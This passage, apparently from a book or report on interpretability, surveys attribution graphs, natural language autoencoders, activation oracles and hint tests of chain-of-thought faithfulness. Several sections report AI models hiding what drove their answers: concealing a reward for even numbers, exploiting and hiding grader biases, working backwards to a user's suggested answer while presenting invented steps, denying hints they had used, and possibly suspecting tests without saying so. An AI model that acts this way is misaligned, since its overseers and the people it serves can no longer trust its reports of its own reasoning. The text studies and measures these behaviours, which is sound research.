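This case was also selected, since Lindsey and colleagues say that the examples they published are successes and that their graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they have tried. According to Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen, several groups have since rebuilt the method for open models such as Gemma and Qwen, so outsiders can try their own prompts.

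### Reliance on a substitute

Attribution graphs describe the substitute model, not Claude. Ameisen and colleagues report that their largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had a reconstruction error of about 22%. For a smaller research model, the best substitute, run without corrections, chose the same next word as the original half the time on prompts where the original was right but not very confident. Predicted influences between features correlated at 0.72 with the measured effects of switching features off. The predictions were reasonably good one layer after a change, but errors grew in later layers.

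Holding attention fixed can also hide how a model reached its answer. When Claude correctly picked option B as the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced "B" to a feature that marks the correct option, but it couldn't show how Claude had worked out which option was correct.

*Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits* uses a tiny network with hand-set weights to demonstrate a more specific fault. The network takes four inputs, a, b, c and d, and outputs yes if a differs from b and c differs from d. Its first layer compares the two pairs, and a single neuron in the second layer combines the results. A transcoder trained on this network gave the right output for all 16 possible inputs, but its second-layer features were never active. It had learned a table of the four input combinations that produce a yes, and computed the final output directly from the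 inputs. The training penalty encourages this because it increases with each active feature, but increases very little when that feature also writes to later layers.

Which circuit the transcoder shows matters once someone intervenes on the network, although one reader objected that it may not matter because a single layer can compute this function. If an engineer cuts the connection between the original network's two layers, the network stops working, and nobody could have predicted this from the transcoder.

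This fault hides steps, however, and the Texas step still appeared. It is therefore more a reason to distrust a graph in which Claude seems to jump straight to an answer than one that shows an intermediate step. The answer "Sacramento" also came from Claude itself rather than from the substitute. If the substitute had badly misdescribed the computation, it would probably have predicted effects that did not occur. Šekrst and Geld consider the Dallas test the best standard available for these reasons, but they note that the features the researchers changed still belong to the transcoder.

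Labelling remains the weakest part of the procedure. Ameisen and colleagues ran all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100 to see exactly when each feature was active, and found that they had mislabelled several features when they had only read passages of text. They had thought one feature meant that a sum ends in 5, but it responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. Few subjects allow such a complete check, and they suggest that labelling errors must be worse for features representing the many shades of refusal.

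### Features that matter less than they seem to

Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, studied how GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". The right answer is the name that has occurred only once. Munigety used an autoencoder to find features that were strongly active for one name and hardly active for others. Removing one of these features weakened GPT-2's preference for that name by 0.7, compared with an average preference of 3.7 for the right name. But when Munigety removed fifteen such features at once, GPT-2 still completed 98% of the sentences correctly.

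More selective features tended to have smaller effects, with a correlation of −0.56, although this figure comes from a small number of features. When Munigety rephrased the sentences or used new names, many features were still active in the right places but had much less influence on the answer. A bank that monitored a "late payment" feature might see it activate reliably for years after it had stopped affecting any scores.

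Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) tested whether scores such as SHAP offer a quick way to find the features that matter, in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*. They split the activations of one GPT-2 layer into 32,768 features and trained probes to predict from these whether a sentence from a film review was favourable. SHAP and related methods then scored each feature's contribution to the probe's output. For comparison, they steered GPT-2 by turning up one feature at a time at the last word, and measured how much this changed the likelihood of "wonderful" relative to "awful" as the next word. The table gives the correlations between the scores and these effects across 116 features.

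| Score | Correlation with size of effect | Correlation with direction of effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SHAP, linear probe | 0.26* | −0.05 |
| Weight in the linear probe | 0.10 | 0.41* |
| SHAP, small neural-network probe | 0.28* | −0.16 |
| Integrated gradients, same probe | 0.28* | −0.05 |
| Gradient times input, same probe | 0.20 | −0.03 |

Asterisks mark correlations that remained significant after correcting for the number of tests. On the neural-network probe, the last three methods had correlations of 0.42 to 0.80 with each other, far higher than their correlations with the effects of steering. Xie and Al-Moubayed conclude that agreement between methods is no evidence that they have found the features that matter.

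That conclusion is sound, but the table isn't a fair test of SHAP. The scores explain the probe, while the steering acts on GPT-2. The probe may rely on features that GPT-2 doesn't use, so SHAP could describe the probe perfectly and still fail this test. The figures for direction also depend largely on chance. With a linear probe, a feature's average SHAP score is its weight times the difference between its average activations in the test and baseline sentences. Both sets of sentences come from the same collection of reviews, so the size and sign of this difference are mostly chance. That may be why the plain weights did so much better.

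Scores for single sentences avoid the averaging. Among active features, these SHAP scores for the linear probe had a weak positive correlation (0.14) with the signed effect of removing each feature. Xie and Al-Moubayed also made known changes to sentences. When they added a favourable or unfavourable clause, SHAP ranked an affected feature above an unaffected one 79% of the time. When they deleted the only emotional word in a sentence, it did so 52% of the time, about the same as guessing. SHAP could have the same difficulty with a missed payment that is left out of a file.

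### Does anything in Claude represent Texas?

Harding's conditions for representation were information, use and the possibility of misrepresentation. The Dallas experiment most clearly meets the condition on use. When the researchers replaced one state's features with another's, the answer changed to the new state's capital, as one would expect if later layers were using the features to determine which state was in question. The Texas features don't seem to affect the answer through a side effect, the way Lucie's late payment affected her score by displacing her bonus.

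The features probably meet the condition on information too. The researchers chose the label "Texas" after reading passages that activated the features, and the features weakened when "Dallas" did. But neuron 221 shows that such passages can depend heavily on the collection they come from. It would be better to know how often the features are active in texts unrelated to Texas and how often they are inactive in texts related to it.

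Misrepresentation is harder to demonstrate. After the swap, Claude's features corresponded to California although the prompt was about Dallas, and it wrongly answered "Sacramento". This shows that the rest of the network will use a state that doesn't match the prompt. But the researchers caused the mismatch, and calling it a false representation of where Dallas is assumes that the features represented the city's location in the first place. If the features only promote the outputs that usually go with them, they worked correctly when they produced "Sacramento".

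An error that Claude made without intervention would be stronger evidence. Suppose someone asked it for the capital of the state containing Texarkana, Arkansas, a town on the border with Texas, and it answered "Austin". If the "Texas" features were active, and replacing them with "Arkansas" features changed the answer to "Little Rock", there would be a good case that Claude had wrongly represented the town as being in Texas.

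## Translating internal states into sentences

In the Dallas experiment, researchers gave Claude's features short labels such as "Texas", but the thought log that Chalmers wants would need whole sentences. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method that produces such sentences directly from an activation. Anthropic's announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), calls this "turning Claude's thoughts into text". The technical paper recommends using the sentences as hypotheses and checking them by other means.

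### From an activation to text and back

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The first, the verbaliser, receives the activations of one layer at one word, in the place where it would normally receive a word. A fixed prompt asks it to describe them, and it produces four or five short passages. The second, the reconstructor, receives only this text and tries to recover the original activations. (SmartCredit can't have an NLA, because a copy of it can't produce English. The bank would first have to replace it with a language model that reads customers' files.)

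Training tries to minimise the average squared distance between the original and the reconstruction:

loss = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

Here h is the original list of activations, scaled to a length of 1, z is the verbaliser's text, and R(z) is what the reconstructor makes of it. Researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − loss / (average of ‖h − mean of h‖²)

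Suppose guessing the mean every time gives an error of 0.5, and the NLA's error is 0.15. The FVE is then 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. Perfect reconstruction would give an FVE of 1.

The reconstructor learns from its errors in the usual way. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning. It produces texts, and training makes the ones that led to good reconstructions more likely. But an unmodified copy of the model produces nonsense when it receives activations in place of a word, so the researchers gave both models a warm start. They gave passages of text to Claude Opus 4.5 and asked it which features a language model would use to predict the next words. The verbaliser learned to produce Claude's answers from the activations, and the reconstructor learned the reverse. The warm start gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, which reinforcement learning raised to between 0.6 and 0.8. A penalty kept the verbaliser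 close to the style it had learned in the warm start.

The loss doesn't require the text to be true, or even readable. In some early runs without the warm start, the text became garbled while the FVE rose. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the final NLAs for a hidden code by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, so the reconstructor wasn't relying on the exact wording.

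However, a paraphrase of a false statement is still false, so this check could miss a code made of false statements. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) found such codes in small networks trained on template stories, where the true content of every activation was known. In all five standard runs, the reconstructor came to depend on false wording. The same wording had little effect on an independently trained reconstructor, which suggests that the wording carried information only between the two models that had trained together.

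### Editing a rhyme

The main evidence for the descriptions comes from changing them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which it rhymed with "rabbit". The NLA's description of the line break already mentioned a rabbit, before Claude had begun the second line. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description. They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference to Claude's activations at the line break:

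new h = h + α‖h‖ × (R(edited) − R(original)) / ‖R(edited) − R(original)‖

The number α sets the strength of the change. When α was large enough, Claude stopped using "rabbit" and usually ended the line with "mouse" or "house". The researchers put the success rate at roughly 50%, and some of the lines were odd, such as one about "a mouse in a house of a cat".

Adding a vector made from the word "mouse" may only make Claude more likely to say "mouse". A second experiment avoids this problem. A user asked Claude for an odd number, but its instructions included a line of code that rewarded even ones. Claude nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and steered Claude with the resulting difference vector, it gave odd numbers much more often than with a random vector. However, the original behaviour was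 fragile and did not seem to occur in the public version of the model.

NLAs also helped explain why an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In one case, the descriptions mentioned Russian long before the answer began, before the word "vodka" appeared in the prompt. The researchers guessed that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a response left in its original language, and they later found such examples. This is good evidence that the descriptions were useful, because the training data could easily have disproved the guess.

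In another test, automated auditors had to find out why a Claude model behaved strangely. Anthropic had trained it to exploit known biases in the program that scored its answers, and to hide this. Anthropic reports that, without access to the training data, auditors with an NLA found the reason in 12% to 15% of attempts, compared with under 3% for auditors with other tools.

### True themes and false details

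NLA descriptions contain many false statements about the text the model has just read. For Opus 4.6, the text supported 64% of claims about its theme, 28% of claims naming a person, work or other entity, and 24% of claims about details such as quotations. One description of a passage about Korean historical records named a particular set of royal annals that the passage didn't mention. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring words were more likely to be true, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise reading for recurring themes.

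Deleting a true claim from a description usually damaged the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, so reconstruction favours truth a little. But deleting a false claim on the right subject did more damage than deleting an unrelated one, so false claims on the right subject can also help reconstruction. The rate of false claims stayed roughly constant during training.

In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained NLAs for three smaller open models and found that unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved. For four NLAs that Anthropic had released, the source text did not support between 76% and 93% of the claims. In one example, the text gives a performer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, while the NLA gave Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell. Two of the wrong surnames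 resemble the right one, which may have been enough to help the reconstructor.

These figures measure agreement with the text, not with the model's processing. In the Russian case, the English prompt did not establish that the user spoke Russian, so a judge would probably have marked that claim unsupported, even though it was the claim that led to the faulty data.

Dingeto tested how much the reconstruction depends on specific claims by replacing 1,517 of them, one at a time, with false ones. Only about 2% of the changes made a noticeable difference, even though the reconstructions scored 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The 2% is a lower bound, because the method often missed a topic that was known to be in the activations. Paraphrasing did little harm, but hiding the content words ruined the reconstruction, so it seems to depend mostly on the general topic.

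### Starting from falsehoods

Claude's guesses shape an NLA's first descriptions, and another experiment in 2026 tested how much they shape its final ones. The researchers used Anthropic's code to train NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and changed only the guesses used in the warm start.

In one control, they ended every guess with a call for the destruction of Carthage, which is unlikely to be part of Qwen's internal states. Reinforcement learning removed the sentence within the first 100 of about 780 rounds. In another control, Claude worked praise for Carthage into its guesses. After 200 rounds, only 0.6% of the descriptions mentioned the city, and one of the two mentions in the final 1,000 descriptions referred to Carthage College. The descriptions had a length limit, and praise for Carthage took up space without helping the reconstructor.

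The researchers then asked Claude to make all its statements false. For a notice about a Latin American textile workshop, Claude traced the craft to 14th-century Portuguese fishing villages. The table compares the resulting NLA with one given an ordinary warm start. A claim counts as plausible if it is true of the passage.

| | Ordinary start | False start |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
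| FVE at the end | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims at the end | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The second NLA reconstructed activations almost as well as the first, although 99.3% of its claims were implausible. Training also made the ordinary NLA less accurate.

Part of the explanation is that Claude still quoted the last word of the passage correctly when it made up everything else. The final paragraph of a description deals with that word, and an NLA trained to produce only this paragraph reached an FVE of 0.67. The false claims were also loosely related to the passage, so the reconstructor could have learned to use them as clues. The penalty for changing style may also have helped preserve the falsehoods, though it didn't preserve the remarks about Carthage.

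The experiment used one small, fairly old model and 20,000 documents, a fifth of the number in Anthropic's own Qwen run. The NLA for Opus 4.6 produced far more accurate claims, so 7.6% is a poor guide to what larger models can do. But the Opus NLA had a lower FVE, 0.61, than either NLA in the table, so a high FVE is no reason to believe a description.

### Identifying a state and describing it

Šekrst and Geld argue that this problem follows from the test itself. In their example, an NLA generates a description of a state as active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and as the model deciding to soften bad news. The first part identifies the state, and the second describes what it does. If the reconstructor can rebuild the state from the first part alone, the second could be replaced by "the model is estimating the reader's social class" without changing the score. They compare this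 to a witness whose description lets the police identify a suspect, but who may be wrong about what the suspect did.

Suppose the bank replaces SmartCredit with a language model, and an NLA produces "The customer paid a bill two weeks late, and the model is counting this against her." If the model lowered Lucie's score only because the late fee had pushed her bonus out of range, only the first half of the sentence is true. That half might still be enough to reconstruct the activations. A good reconstruction score would then support the claim that the state carries information about the late payment, but not that the late payment was the model's reason.

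One objection is that editing the descriptions changed what Claude did. Šekrst and Geld reply that an edited word directs the reconstructor to a different region of activation space, whether or not the word correctly describes what that region does. Any support for the description comes from Claude's behaviour after the edit, not from the reconstruction score. They add that the state in the reward experiment might be a belief about rewards, a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards certain outputs, since all of these would respond to the edit the same way.

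They are right about the score, but the interventions are evidence of more than identification, because changing "reward" to "penalty" moved Claude's answers in the direction the words' meaning predicts. However, the reconstructor can turn any sentence into activations, including one that was never true of Claude. A vector for "even numbers are penalised" might therefore push Claude towards odd numbers even if the original description was wrong, and comparing it with a random vector doesn't rule this out. A better control would start from a description known to be false, such as one that mentions a giraffe at the line break, and change "giraffe" to "mouse". If Claude then rhymed with "mouse" just as often, the rhyme experiment would be evidence that the reconstructor can influence Claude's output, but not that the verbaliser's original description was accurate.

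Šekrst and Geld propose making such edits routine. If changing a descriptive clause leaves the reconstruction the same, researchers should mark the clause as unverified. If the reconstruction changes, they should use the difference to steer the model and see whether it behaves as the clause predicts. This would be an improvement, but it needs the same control.

Šekrst and Geld also worry that independent checks are hardest to find where people most want to use NLAs, such as in finding out whether Claude suspects that it is being tested but doesn't say so. According to Anthropic, descriptions suggested this suspicion on 26% of the problems in a well-known coding test and in under 1% of ordinary conversations. Rewriting test prompts to look more realistic tended to lower the rate. Šekrst and Geld point out that a state that responded only to artificial wording or the format of test questions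 would show the same pattern. The comparisons are good evidence that some state differs between tests and ordinary use, but they don't show whether that state is a suspicion.

### Putting questions to an activation

An NLA describes whatever helps the reconstructor, which may not be what a researcher wants to know. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, put placeholder symbols in the oracle's prompt, followed by a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" At each placeholder, they add one of the other model's activation vectors, v, to the oracle's own internal state, s, after rescaling it to the same length:

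new s = s + ‖s‖ × v/‖v‖

Researchers trained oracles on about a million examples. Some were questions about the instructions a model had received, some were yes-or-no questions about a text, and the rest required the oracle to give the words before or after the activations. Unlike an NLA's loss, this training rewards correct answers, but only on questions whose answers are already known.

The most convincing test used models that other researchers had trained to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of reading a model's internal states. The word wasn't in the text, so the oracle couldn't have found it by reconstructing the text.

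*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports that oracles often gave answers too vague to check, and gave confident but made-up answers when asked for specifics. Many of their apparent successes came from "text inversion", in which an oracle recovers nearby text from the activations and bases its answer on that text. An oracle may also draw on its own general knowledge, which is consistent with the results of *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025). If asked why a bank's model gave Lucie a low score, an oracle could recover the words "paid late" and add general knowledge about banks. Its answer would sound right even if the model had ignored the late payment. *Building Better Activation Oracles* reports modest improvements from training on questions that are harder to answer by text inversion.

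Because oracles are often wrong, it would help to know when to believe them. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) compares ways of measuring an oracle's confidence, using 20 secret words and four oracles. Confidence is well calibrated if, for example, answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. The ranges in the table cover the four oracles, and the AUC here measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

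| Source of the confidence | Right answers | Calibration error | AUC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The oracle states a number | 22–43% | 0.56–0.78 | 0.40–0.53 |
| Probability of the answer word | 22–43% | 0.04–0.26 | 0.67–0.91 |
| Agreement among 20 sampled answers | 22–43% | 0.06–0.18 | 0.72–0.89 |
| Choice from a list of the 20 words | 53–65% | 0.08–0.13 | 0.92–0.96 |

The oracle's stated confidence was useless. One oracle gave 100% confidence both when it correctly named "blue" and when it got the same word wrong. Agreement among its repeated answers was 75% when it was right and 10% when it was wrong. Giving the oracle a list of answers to choose from worked best, partly because its free answers were often generic words like "secret" or "password".

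A bank could use the list method by giving an oracle "late payment", "overdraft" and "low income" as possible reasons for Lucie's score. But the method always picks from the list, so it would return one of the three even if the real cause was the missing bonus.

### Rewarding fewer false claims

Lek and colleagues think that some of the trouble with NLAs comes from having the reconstructor produce a single best guess. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right, and the verbaliser describes it as "horizontal". This rules out two of the four directions, but left and right average to zero, so the reconstructor's best guess is no better than before and the verbaliser is not rewarded. Their alternative, Flow-NLA, also gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation, from which it has to remove the noise. If the copy lies between "up" and "right", then "horizontal"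 is enough to show that the activation points right, and the verbaliser is rewarded.

Flow-NLA's descriptions were about as useful as those of ordinary NLAs for answering questions about the text. The share of unsupported claims fell from 84% to 72% for Qwen2.5-7B, from 78% to 61% for Gemma-3-12B and from 81% to 73% for Apertus-v1.5-8B, but most claims were still unsupported. Lek and colleagues acknowledge that the new reward, like the old one, doesn't require claims to be true.

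A more direct remedy is to reward truth. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) had Claude check descriptions against the text and likely continuations of it. When they used this reward throughout training, the verbaliser made fewer false claims mainly by becoming vague. For example, a notice about a Korean-language event became an announcement "involving Korean language or cultural participation". Using the reward only for a final 50 rounds made the claims more accurate with much less vagueness. But Claude was told to ignore claims about the model's inner state, since it couldn't check them. A claim that the model was counting the late payment against Lucie would therefore not affect the reward, whether it was true or false.

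Bazzani and Mossing also tested whether NLAs can help explain a wrong answer. They gave Qwen3-8B 30 multiple-choice questions with a black square beside each correct option, then one with the square beside a wrong option. If Qwen got the last question wrong, they removed the square and asked again to find out whether it had caused the mistake. Claude then judged from the NLA's description whether the square had misled Qwen.

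Its judgments improved during the first 100 rounds of the NLA's training but not during the next 400, and none of the changes to the method clearly helped. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done in other circumstances. They cite a study by Karvonen and others, in which NLAs were no better than the transcript alone for predicting whether a change to the prompt would change a model's behaviour. The researchers themselves had tested whether the square mattered by removing it and running Qwen again.

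## Whether language models report their own reasons accurately

If the bank replaced SmartCredit with a language model that reads customers' files, Lucie could do what she would do with a loan officer and ask it why it refused her. Suppose it answers, "Because you paid a card bill two weeks late." This looks like a far more direct route to its reasons than a probe or a decoded activation. Nobody has to guess a label for a direction in activation space. The answer is a whole sentence in words whose public meaning is settled, and on an externalist view the model can inherit that meaning from the people who wrote its training text. (This assumes that the model isn't using English words for alien contents, but Lucie has no special reason to suspect that it is.)

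An applicant can understand a model's explanation for refusing her without knowing whether it is true. If the explanation given is "Because you paid late", she may understand it correctly even if the model refused her because of her postcode. Checking the explanation requires evidence about the decision that doesn't come from the model's own account.

### Carrying the one

Lindsey and colleagues, who ran the Dallas experiment, made such a check on a small sum. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for 36 + 59 in one word, and it answered 95. When they asked how it got the answer, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added 3, 5 and 1 to make 9.

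To add 36 and 59, Claude used two parallel paths of internal features. On one path, features for "something near 36" and "something near 60" led to a feature for sums near 92. On the other, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 led to a feature for sums ending in 5. Together the two paths gave 95, and neither carried a 1.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests why Claude's explanation of how it adds differs from the method it uses. Claude may have learned to explain sums by imitating explanations that people had written, but it had to learn to do the addition itself without such a guide. Training a model to predict text does not obviously make its explanations match its methods.

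The attribution graph can miss steps, so it doesn't completely rule out carrying. But an intervention supported the last-digit path. The feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" was also active when Claude predicted the year of a journal volume. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for "ends in 9 plus ends in 9", the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. Other models don't seem to add by the schoolbook method either. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three mid-sized models represent numbers as points on a helix, and propose that the models add by manipulating the helix.

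Claude's account is still a good justification, since anyone who follows the steps can see that 95 is right. But Claude gives a normative reason for believing the answer and presents it as how it reached the answer. This does little harm with a sum. In Lucie's case, "you paid late" could also be a sound reason to refuse her and yet have played no part in the refusal.

### Adding a cue to the question

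One sum can't show how often such mistakes happen. To measure that, researchers use a hint test, which they can repeat thousands of times without looking inside the model. Suppose the bank's model approves Lucie's file, but refuses it when the tester adds a note saying that a senior manager would turn her down. The note changed the decision, so the tester checks whether the model's explanation mentions it. Most hint tests examine the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before its answer.

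In 2023, Turpin and colleagues introduced a method that biases a model towards an answer and checks whether its stated reasoning mentions the bias. In one version, they showed models example questions in which the first option was always correct. The models then chose the first option more often on new questions, but their reasoning didn't mention the pattern. In 2025, Chen and colleagues tried six kinds of hint on models trained to reason at length. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

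Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, extended the test to 12 models with downloadable weights, the newest of them from early 2026. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint, and again with each of six hints pointing to the same wrong answer. Young counted a hint as influential if the model switched to the hinted answer, and calculated

acknowledgement rate = switched answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint / all switched answers

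The rates ran from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size hardly predicted the rate. The table gives the results for the five hints that consisted of added text. Claude Sonnet 4 judged the answers in the third column. For the last column, a program searched for telltale phrases and passed unclear cases to three other models.

| Hint | Switched answers | Acknowledged, by Claude's judgment | Acknowledged, by phrases and panel |
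| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| You chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Hidden tags give this as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Unauthorised access to the answer key revealed this | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The result in the professor's row depends heavily on what counts as an acknowledgement. The program accepted any phrase such as "the professor believes", while Claude had to decide whether the reasoning relied on the professor. A model that writes "The professor believes C, but let me work it out", and then works its way to C, has mentioned the hint without admitting that it had any influence. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) also uses the looser standard for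 a similar hint, instructing its judge to look for any reference to a professor, an academic authority or Stanford.

The wording of the hints also affects how often models acknowledge them. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 74.8% of influential hints in Young's test, nearly twice the rate Chen and colleagues found. But Young's hints were more explicit, the judge was more lenient, and the provider may have updated the model. The higher rates from 2026 are therefore not good evidence that models have become more likely to disclose what influenced their answers.

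A model may also fail to mention a hint because the hint did not influence its answer. A model that rates two options about equally can switch between them merely because the prompt has changed. Young's sixth hint added no text and only moved the wrong answer to first place, yet 186 of 5,976 answers switched to it. If as many answers switched by chance in the "earlier conversation" test, more than a quarter of its 650 cases would be switches that the hint did not cause.

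Lucie would probably see only the final answer, not the reasoning before it. By a rough keyword count, the influenced models referred to the hint in their reasoning about 87.5% of the time, but in their final answers only 28.6% of the time. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93.0% and zero. Young suggests that the models recognise the influence and then suppress it. A more mundane explanation is that the prompt asked for one answer, and a short answer leaves out nearly everything. In either case, a bank that kept the reasoning and sent Lucie only the answer would withhold the more informative text.

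### Omissions and false denials

An explanation that omits a cue is different from one that makes a false statement about it. If the model's explanation to Lucie cites her late payment and low income, both facts may have counted against her, even though the manager's note was the deciding factor. If the explanation states that nobody recommended a refusal, it is false. Models sometimes produce false statements of this kind. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes earlier tests in which reasoning models wrote "I don't see any hints in this question" and gave the hinted answer anyway.

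Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that hint tests confuse unfaithful explanations with incomplete ones. A few sentences can't include everything that influenced a calculation spread over billions of weights, so a missing hint may be the result of compression. Their own hint tests on three small models gave the usual gloomy result, with at least 80% of influenced explanations leaving out the hint. They then drew many explanations for each question and calculated the chance that at least one in *k* mentions it:

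chance = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

Here *n* is the number of explanations that led to the hinted answer, *c* is how many of them mention the hint, and C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. With a professor's hint and 16 attempts, the chance was close to 90% for Google's Gemma-3-4B and below 50% for the other two models. With answers hidden in tags or marked by black squares, more attempts made little difference.

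Zaman and Srivastava take the rise as a sign that the explanations were merely incomplete, but drawing more explanations doesn't make any of them longer. A model that mentions the manager's note one time in ten has roughly an 80% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 letters, but Lucie gets only one. The result does show that the model can mention the note, which is useful to an auditor who can ask repeatedly.

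An explanation isn't false merely because it leaves something out. How much the omission matters depends on what the reader wants to know. Lucie wants to know what would have changed the decision. If the model leaves out the manager's note, she may spend a year repairing her payment record when the quickest remedy was to have the note removed.

### Reasoning that helps to produce the answer

Claude explained its sum after giving the answer, so the explanation couldn't have contributed to it. A chain of thought comes before the answer, and the model generates each new word using the text it has already written. If it writes "carry the 1" in the middle of a long addition, the next digit may depend on those words.

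In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether models' answers changed when mistakes were inserted into their written reasoning or the reasoning was paraphrased. The models relied heavily on the reasoning in some tasks and mostly ignored it in others. Larger and more capable models produced less faithful reasoning on most of the tasks. Zaman and Srivastava took explanations that had left out a hint and replaced the entire reasoning with three dots. In many settings, the answer changed in more than 20% of cases. They also found that a hint can change the written reasoning without appearing in it, and that the changed reasoning then helps to change the answer.

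There is good evidence that a model's written reasoning can be part of the process that produces its answer, but it doesn't follow that the text gives the model's reasons correctly. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and told it that the user had worked the problem out by hand and got 4. Claude can't compute that cosine directly. Its features showed that it worked backwards, dividing 4 by 5 to get 0.8 and then writing 0.8 as if it had calculated the cosine. When the researchers changed the user's answer, Claude's reasoning consistently arrived at the new one. By contrast, when Claude had to find the square root of 64 as a step towards the square root of 0.64, it wrote 8 whatever answer the user suggested.

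The written 0.8 probably helped produce the 4, since the next step was to multiply it by 5. A test that replaced the reasoning with dots could therefore classify it as faithful. But Claude presented 0.8 as its reason for the answer, when it had chosen 0.8 to reach the suggested answer. A bank's model could do the same with the manager's note, by first deciding on a refusal and then writing a harsh assessment of Lucie's late payment to support it.

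Written reasoning is more dependable on problems that a model can't solve without it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) distinguishes these from easier problems, on which a model may write out its reasoning from habit but doesn't need to. Scoring one mortgage application is probably one of the easier problems. The set of problems that require written reasoning is probably shrinking, since OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) and the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) indicate that models can increasingly reason without writing their reasoning down.

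### Macbeth's taste in flats

The best evidence on the other side comes from models whose preferences the researchers chose. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to make choices for 100 characters, each facing a different kind of choice. Macbeth, for example, was always buying a flat. Each character had a random weight between −100 and +100 for each of five attributes, and chose the option with the higher weighted total.

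Suppose flats have only two attributes, and Macbeth gives high ceilings a weight of −60 and quiet surroundings a weight of +90. A flat that scores 1 for ceilings and 0.5 for quiet gets −60 + 45 = −15. One that scores 0.2 and 0.3 gets −12 + 27 = 15, so Macbeth chooses the second flat. The models were given 50 such choices for each character but were never given the weights.

Plunkett and colleagues then gave the models new choices and used them to estimate the weights the models were using. In separate conversations, they asked the models how heavily they were weighing each attribute. The models couldn't see their choices, and because the weights were random, they couldn't guess them from common sense about flats. In a second stage, the researchers trained the models on correct reports for half of the characters and tested them on the other half. The table shows the correlation between the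 weights the models reported and the ones they used, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Reports compared with the weights in use | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original model, guessing the trained model's weights | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After learning the preferences | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After also practising reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| New characters without trained preferences, before practice | 0.46 | 0.40 |
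| The same, after practice | 0.71 | 0.70 |

These results are impressive, especially the second row, because no one had yet taught the models to report anything about the weights. The results refute the view that a language model's account of its decisions can only repeat what people usually say. The last two rows matter for practical use because they concern preferences that the researchers hadn't put into the models. They are weaker evidence of self-knowledge, though, because common sense about what most people want could guide both the choices and the reports.

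It is less clear how the models did this. Plunkett and colleagues say that they didn't test whether the models were introspecting, and that training on the choices might also have taught the models to describe them correctly. Because the choices involved characters, a model could have learned "Macbeth hates high ceilings" and used that fact both to choose and to report, without observing anything about its own decision.

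The reports also concern general weights, but Lucie asked about one decision. A model could correctly report a weight of −40 for late payments and still have refused her because of the manager's note. The results of the hint test and the Macbeth test are therefore compatible. A model can describe its usual policy fairly accurately and omit what was unusual about a particular case, which is often what a refused customer most needs to know.

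### Knowing more than an outsider

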